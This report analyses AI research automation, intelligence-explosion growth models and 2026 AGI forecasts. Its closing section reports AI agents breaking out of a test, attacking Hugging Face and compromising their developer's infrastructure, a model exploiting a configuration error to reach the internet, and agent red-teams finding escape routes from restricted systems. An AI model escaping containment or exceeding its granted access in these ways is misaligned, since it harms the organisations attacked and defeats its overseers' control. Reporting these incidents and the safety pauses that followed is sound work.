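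OpenAI's figures can be roughly converted to METR's scale by treating the two groups as tasks that take 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting the same kind of curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These numbers are very rough, because each fit uses only two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But they may help explain why people can disagree about the same records. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's suite, while the horizon at 80% hardly changed. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it.

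The October level of 2.2 hours is also far short of a working week. Part of the gap may come from how people measure task length. OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take instead of timing anyone, and the same task counts as shorter for an employee who knows the code, who will usually finish faster than a newcomer. But real research also requires agents to deal with vague instructions and unfamiliar internal systems. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. These rates differ much more than those for the two groups of task lengths.

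## Would automated AI research cause an intelligence explosion?

Automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion only if it added research labour faster than improvements became harder to find. Published estimates lean slightly towards an explosion, but most are too uncertain to rule out the opposite.

### Good's missing premise

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, which Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

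Good's conclusion also requires research labour to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of further improvements, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. For example, if every new design takes twice as much research as the one before, and each machine works three times as fast as its predecessor, each design takes two-thirds as long as the last and progress accelerates. If each machine works only 1.5 times as fast, each design takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows even though every machine is better than any human researcher.

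Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, but they mostly study a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or compute. A burst that packed ten years of progress into one and then stopped would meet Chan's definition but not Cunningham's.

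### The growth model

Several recent models of the feedback loop borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how new ideas drive economic growth:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. *L* is the amount of research labour, and λ determines how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The last number, β, determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

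growth rate = L^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Steady growth then requires more and more researchers, as economists have found in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A*, in suitable units, gives

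growth rate = A^(λ−β)

This rises with *A* if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes AI about 2.8 times as efficient, which supplies more than enough new researchers for the next doubling. If r is 1, growth continues at the same rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

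The table shows how much efficiency would improve after full automation if β were 1 and efficiency were growing threefold a year at the start.

| Time since full automation | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | 2.6 times | 3 times | 4.9 times |
| 18 months | 3.8 times | 5.2 times | 32 times |
| Growth rate at 18 months, compared with the start | 0.67 | 1 | 5.7 |

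With r = 1.5, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 1.6 years, so progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. With r = 0.7, the growth rate halves in about three years. The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first six months, so an outside observer might not recognise an explosion until it was well under way.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. The r = 1.5 case assumes that λ is also 1.5, so doubling the researchers would more than double the pace. If λ can't exceed 1, as growth economists usually assume, a tenfold acceleration would take at least 2.5 years at the same r.

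### What the model leaves out

The equation has no term for compute used in experiments, for data or for the time it takes to train a model. It also sets no upper limit on efficiency. With r = 1.5, efficiency becomes infinite after about 1.8 years, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Ord argues that it can still be useful, just as exponential growth can describe a population well until food runs out.

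My worked cases also leave out the sudden increase in labour when automation arrives. Chan and colleagues get their estimate of millions of automated researchers by dividing the 10 trillion or so tokens that OpenAI can generate each day by the 500,000 or so that a model uses to do a researcher's daily work, which gives about 20 million. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. If λ were 0.5, even a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress only about 32 times as fast at first. That initial speedup could still be dramatic, even if r were below 1 and progress later slowed. In practice, a shortage of compute for experiments would probably prevent much of it.

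The model also simplifies by counting researchers without regard to their quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that this implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord similarly argues that, because *A* measures efficiency, the standard model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour with no increase in intelligence. He thinks the model may understate what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

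### Diminishing returns

The parameter r measures how far extra labour outweighs diminishing returns, so an estimate above 1 is the main reply to people who expect those returns to stop an explosion. Nobody has fully automated AI research, so the estimates have to come from data on past research. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI and measured research labour by the number of people publishing papers. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. An earlier study of computer chess, which Tadepalli includes in a comparison of published results, estimated r at 0.83.

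Chan and colleagues calculate, using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. Their calculation starts with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, or growing about sixfold a year. If it started with threefold annual growth, the same speedup would take about two years.

The average value of λ in this calculation is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is suspiciously high, because one would expect some of the new researchers to get in each other's way. The most likely explanation is that compute was growing rapidly at the same time and the estimates of researchers' effect include some of the effect of compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that r would be lower if compute stopped growing, which is the situation they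 are trying to predict.

Other errors could go in the opposite direction. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after pretraining and improvements to the software around a model. They also measure how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. I think r > 1 is a reasonable guess given the evidence, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

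### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration now, while people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(efficiency gained from extra research) × (extra research per index point) × (index points gained from efficiency) > 1

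They set the first quantity to 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They estimate the third at 6.5, so a 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The second quantity must then be at least 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive. That would eventually make AI about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point, and the cycle could continue without outside help.

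The best available estimate is that each one-point increase in a model's score makes engineers only about 9% more productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

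At that rate, each point of progress produces a little over half of another point, which produces a little over a quarter of a point, and so on. One point gained from outside the loop, such as from more chips, would eventually become about 2.3 points. AI can therefore speed up progress considerably without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before doesn't show whether the speedup is self-sustaining.

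The comparison between 9% and 15% is very rough. The fourfold gain is probably too high, but 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models seem to add more to research per point than older ones did. The threshold also depends on which published estimate of efficiency growth is used. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of tenfold a year. If I put that into their formula and leave everything else the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, and AI progress would already be self-sustaining. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

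This result doesn't contradict the estimates of r above 1, because those describe what would happen after full automation. Chan and colleagues accept that the productivity gains so far are too small to trigger an explosion, though they expect newer systems to be close to the threshold.

### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its products. The rest went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company suddenly had a million more researchers but no more chips, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

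Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out how serious this problem is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least 1% as large as a frontier training run. If efficiency doubles, a company can do twice as much with each chip, but its frontier run and its smallest informative experiment also become effectively twice as large, so it can run no more experiments than before.

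Whitfill and Wu also used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how well one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive.

The main reply is that small experiments may be enough, as they were when DeepMind planned Chinchilla. Automated researchers might find ways to extrapolate much further from them, or find improvements that need fewer experiments. They could also devote an enormous amount of labour to choosing experiments carefully.

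Some improvements, however, help only at large scale. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how fixed compute could limit progress with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 10 units, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's result. Developers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute, and they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

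The supply of computing power is unlikely to stop growing, since better models bring in money for more chips. But factories and data centres take years to build, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This is why most discussions of a very rapid explosion focus on software.

### Tasks that AI can't do

By Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI can't speed up will eventually limit the pace of research. Chan and colleagues reply that a bottleneck need not last if automation advances quickly enough. They cite a theoretical paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which found that automating both software and hardware research could cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks if it happened fast enough. But researchers have no good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks will matter.

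Tadepalli makes the reply more precise by separating two kinds of progress. Capability, in this model, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. (Doing a task better also counts as efficiency.) An explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

- If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the tasks it can already do, while people hold up the rest.
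- If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour more thinly across them.

In this model, progress can keep accelerating without full automation, provided the share of work that only people can do keeps shrinking quickly enough. As AI takes over more tasks, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer of them, so halving that share at least doubles the maximum amount of research they can support.

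Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by comparing growth in AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in laboratory staff, about 2.4-fold a year. This gives a return of 1.07, and anything above 1 is enough for an intelligence explosion. The return for capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests instead. In the baseline estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, which gives a return of 3.45.

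| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions held, with each input drawn from a range based on published studies. It is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. Measuring efficiency growth better would reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of all the other inputs combined.

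I am less confident about the capability estimate, because the few task lengths in METR's suite may not represent the work of an AI laboratory. If research contains more long projects than in the baseline, each doubling of the horizon might automate only 30% of the remaining work. The model also includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent an explosion.

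### Waiting for the next model

Even a highly capable automated researcher has to wait for training runs to finish, and the longest take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one model after pretraining, or shorten the runs by using more efficient algorithms. They have no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

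Ord shows that this delay has a large effect on the mathematics. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps produce the next, but in reality progress comes in steps. If every step takes at least a fixed amount of time, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, so capability can't become infinite in finite time, however large the steps are.

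Progress can become infinite only if the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord gives an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. They would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. But chip factories and training runs take some minimum time, so this sequence is impossible in practice.

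An explosion in Cunningham's strict sense is therefore much less likely than the standard equation suggests. One in Chan's looser sense is still possible, because progress can accelerate very quickly without becoming infinite. In one of Ord's examples, capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third.

Generation time is still a serious obstacle to Chan's version. At the ordinary pace, AI becomes three times as efficient each year, or about a third more efficient every three months. If each round took three months, progress ten times as fast would require every round to make AI about 16 times as efficient. Some loops are much shorter, since an agent can rewrite its own harness in minutes, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

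He finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would accelerate as machines replaced people and each round became shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then eventually level off as AI approached some limit. That limit might come from hardware, training data or the basic design of neural networks, and could be well below the highest intelligence physically possible.

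### Several laboratories at once

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, 60% of the benefit survives, and the next improvement is 5% harder to find. Then R = χ*a*/σ = 0.6 × 10/5 = 1.2, and each gain leads to a larger one. If slow human review reduces the surviving share to 40%, R falls to 0.8 and each gain leads to a smaller one. The same AI system could therefore cause an intelligence explosion at one company but not at another with slower review.

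In the simplest version of the model, more chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of an explosion, and progress at a company that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary. Burtsev also finds that a delay limits how quickly gains build up. If R is 1.2, a small gain can grow by at most about 20% per development cycle, no matter how much research the company does in the meantime. As good ideas within a research approach run out, σ rises and R may drop below 1 again.

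The paper's most novel part concerns several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose that one unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but they could together, because if both improve by one unit, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round. Estimates based on one company, like the 9% for Anthropic, could therefore understate the feedback across the industry. Laboratories try to keep their best methods secret, which limits the effect, but they also hire each other's staff and read the same papers.

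*From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) discusses three possible routes to superintelligence besides self-improvement: scaling up AGI, finding a new approach to AI, and combining large numbers of AI agents into a collective. Weak feedback would not rule out any of these. The paper also concludes that AI progress might keep accelerating after AGI arrives, so people may be wrong to imagine AGI as a single step that changes everything at once.

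### Better at what?

An explosion in AI research might not produce a machine that is better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so they could improve much faster.

Training data is one reason to expect this. AI research gives quick and fairly clear feedback, but in biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, an agent may have to wait for slow, expensive experiments whose results may be hard to interpret. An automated researcher could probably design better ways to learn from such data, but the experiments would still take longer than running code because cells need time to grow.

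The gains could be narrow even within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could cause a growth spurt that soon ends. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute, making one 100 times as efficient reduces the total by only about half. Other improvements have a natural maximum. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

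How researchers measure the explosion also matters. Ord points out that a model's METR time horizon could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, because it would only mean that the model never failed at the kinds of task in METR's suite. The model might still be unable to learn continually or have an original idea.

Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating its own parameters while people use it.

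## How do forecasters use the results of these programmes?

Forecasters use three main methods to turn research results into predicted dates for artificial general intelligence. Some extend a measured trend, some model the inputs to AI research and the feedback between them, and others ask people who follow the field. The dates in the main forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050.

### Extending a trend

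An extrapolation needs a starting point, a growth rate and a target. METR's new task suite puts the 50% time horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours and the horizon doubles every *d* months, it will reach *T* hours after *d* × log₂(*T*/40) months.

The table counts from Astra's launch in September 2026. It compares a doubling time of four months, close to the recent rate, with the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. A working month is 167 hours, the figure METR's Megan Kinniment used in an interview described in 張's *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主* (2025).

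| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 | 6 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | December 2029 | 17 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | August 2029 | November 2031 | 27 months |

Every doubling adds three months to the gap, so the growth rate matters more the further away the target is. The starting point matters less. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip points out that it makes little difference whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that error moves every date by less than two months.

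The required success rate makes a bigger difference. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was about a tenth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio held, a forecaster who required 80% would add 14 months to each date in the faster column and 24 months to each in the slower one.

None of these targets is AGI, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that readers had taken METR's original study as a prediction of AGI within five years, when it contained little about AGI. A forecaster has to decide which horizon would be enough, which can't be determined from the data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to think that an AI able to replace a company's programmers would need an 80% horizon of three years. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead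 (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. At a four-month doubling time, that change brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

### Modelling research inputs

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. Those who use an input model project compute, research labour and algorithmic efficiency separately, and count AI's work as part of the labour. They can therefore predict a slowdown when compute runs short or an acceleration when AI takes over more of the research.

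The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, runs one of the best-known models of this kind. The model's first milestone was the automated coder, reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much compute and efficiency reaching this milestone would take. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

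Forecasters now prefer to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. They track the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. If engineers go from 1.5 times to 2 times their unaided speed, this quantity doubles from 0.5 to 1. Forecasters extrapolate this growth until the uplift reaches the level expected from an automated coder.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts because of METR's November report on Anthropic. They took the report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They now focus on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They estimated its date in several ways.

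| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

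The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence, relying heavily on METR's report and on what Anthropic and its staff say about their own work. The date in the last row is the least secure. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%. The runs that pass the filter were therefore very unlikely under the model, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong. The dates were later when the runs also had to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which made the acceleration more gradual.

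The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. It roughly corresponds to attributing 80% of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration to AI, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Attributing 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.3, the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

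METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, which supports the early dates. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other forecasters can't check it.

### Asking experts

Surveys can take in evidence that no model includes, but respondents rarely have to explain how they reached their dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that FRI defined AGI as a system that beats the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date for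 AGI was 2050.

That median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and gives a conditional median of 2050, thinks there is only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked 2,778 of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave a 50% chance by 2047.

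Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, is quicker to respond to news. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the site's median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2033 by early 2026. In July 2026, Metaculus listed a date of October 2032.

| Forecaster | When | What has to arrive | Condition | Forecast |
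|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | None | Median October 2032 |
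| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No major disruption to science | Median 2047 |
| FRI's experts | April to May 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at 90% of non-physical work | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

### Definitions or the feedback loop?

Some of this spread comes from differences between the questions. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for doing every task better and more cheaply, although the two questions sound much alike. Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, with a median of August 2028. The median for its stricter question is four years later, probably partly because that question includes a robotics test in which the system must assemble a complicated model car.

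The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a forecast more than 20 years earlier than that of FRI's experts. Its definition is at least as demanding as FRI's, so definitions can't explain the gap. The timing of the survey explains only a little of it. FRI's panel answered before Astra came out, but Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the automated coder to mid-2028 in early April.

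Ramez Naam argues that agents do much worse on OpenAI's real research tasks than on METR's tests. Forecasters can use this argument to reassess progress while keeping Kokotajlo's definition of an automated coder, including its 80% horizon of one working year. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% horizon on METR's suite reached three hours in April 2026. The rough conversion of OpenAI's records gave 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October.

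| Evidence | 80% horizon | Assumed doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | 3 hours (April 2026) | 4 months | Mid-2029 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 16 minutes (October 2026) | 4 months | Early 2031 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 16 minutes (October 2026) | 23 months, the rate from March to October | About 2050 |

Every row uses the same definition, but the dates differ by more than 20 years. Naam's lower starting point accounts for less than two of those years, and slower growth accounts for the rest. A change of a few percentage points in OpenAI's success rates would move the last date by years. Real research tasks are also messier than METR's, so a shorter horizon on them might be enough to replace programmers. Still, the exercise shows that Naam's most important question is whether agents are becoming reliable quickly, rather than how good they are today.

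The same question affects beliefs about the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 9% per index point, below the roughly 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The AI Futures Project expects the return to keep rising, as it seems to have done recently, and this is one of the ways it arrives at a 2027 forecast. METR's finding about Anthropic supports this expectation. It doesn't answer Naam's question about what happens when people delegate real research, because the index behind it mostly measures tasks with checkable answers.

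The definition of AGI also matters less to forecasters who expect strong feedback. If a superhuman AI researcher could quickly learn every other job, as the AI Futures Project thinks plausible, the dates for different definitions would be only months apart. With weak feedback, AI would improve at different rates in robotics, biology and management, and the choice of definition could move the date by decades.

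### If a new method is needed

Forecasters who use trend lines and input models mostly assume that present methods, or gradual improvements to them, will be enough to reach AGI. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, its date depends on when someone has that idea, which forecasters can't predict by extending a trend.

If the field has a 10% chance each year of finding the missing idea, the chance that someone has found it passes 50% in the seventh year. At 5% a year, it passes 50% in the 14th year. If AGI needs two ideas, and nobody can look for the second until someone has found the first, the chance that the field has found both passes 50% in the 17th year, even at 10% a year. With a constant annual chance, each year without a discovery makes the expected date a year later, however much benchmark scores have risen.

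Like Demis Hassabis, many forecasters are unsure whether present methods are missing an idea needed for AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives present methods a 50% chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2030, and thinks that otherwise AGI will need one discovery, with a 10% chance each year from 2027. Even if the discovery led to AGI at once, 2042 would be the first year by which this forecaster could expect AGI with 90% confidence. The median is 2030 or slightly earlier, so a headline that gave only the median would omit the gap of about 12 years between the two dates.

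A late discovery could also make progress abrupt. Companies are building enormous data centres for language models, and many of the same chips could run a new method. Its inventors would not face the wait for hardware that the developers of earlier neural networks did. The longer the discovery takes, the more compute will be available when it comes. Automated researchers could also speed up the search. If they raised the annual chance of a discovery from 10% to 20%, the cumulative chance would pass 50% in the fourth year instead of the seventh.

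But more compute only helps a method that can use it. Meta's RoboJEPA, for example, needs more robot data as well as more compute. A method that learns from slow real-world experiments would have the same problem. An abrupt jump is most likely if the new idea works on data that companies already have or can generate in software.

### The record so far

Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated measurable progress. In October 2026, Todd, who is on FRI's panel, compared predictions with results. Most forecasters had expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but their revenue had passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026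 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

The largest forecasting error was in pure mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize each. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof, but Todd counts hundreds of other important open problems that AI had solved by October.

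These results are good evidence that forecasters were too cautious about maths and programming. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a program or an expert can check the answers in these two fields, and AI that beats the forecasts in maths may not be beating them in management or medicine. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now were right, as Todd acknowledges.

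Company leaders' predictions have been too early, but not always by much. Todd finds that what they said would happen in six months mostly took six to 18. Their predictions of AGI itself have been less accurate. TechBullion reports that Elon Musk predicted it for 2025, moved the date to 2026 and said at Davos in January that it would arrive by the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the same meeting that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). His prediction therefore runs until January 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents working without help still failed most research tasks of four to eight hours, which suggests that Amodei was too optimistic, though research is harder to automate than ordinary programming.

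OpenAI said it had met its September 2026 deadline for an automated research intern, but it had chosen the definition and made the measurements itself. Its March 2028 deadline for an automated researcher will be just as hard to judge unless OpenAI sets a success rate in advance. The *State of AI Report*, published each year by the investor Nathan Benaich, gives "AGI 2027" as its latest prediction without defining it, which makes that hard to judge too. The report does at least score its past predictions, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

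The AI Futures Project has been unusually open about its errors. In February 2026, its researchers judged that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*. By August they put it at 70% to 90%, and in November they wrote that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecast dates have also swung. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that their December 2025 model put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. By November 2026, they expected the more demanding superhuman researcher in 2027. Revising forecasts as evidence changes is sensible, but swings this large suggest that the November dates could easily move by years again.

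### Deliberate slowdowns

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. An unconditional forecast also has to include the chance of a slowdown. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 were 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown were 40% likely, the overall chance would be 44%. Events in 2026 make this adjustment hard to leave out.

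In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken out of a test, attacked the company Hugging Face and compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

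The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI closed. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

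OpenAI's data from August shows why pausing work on one model may slow research less than it seems to. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra to more secure systems because early tests suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, GPU allocation to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. According to OpenAI, the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

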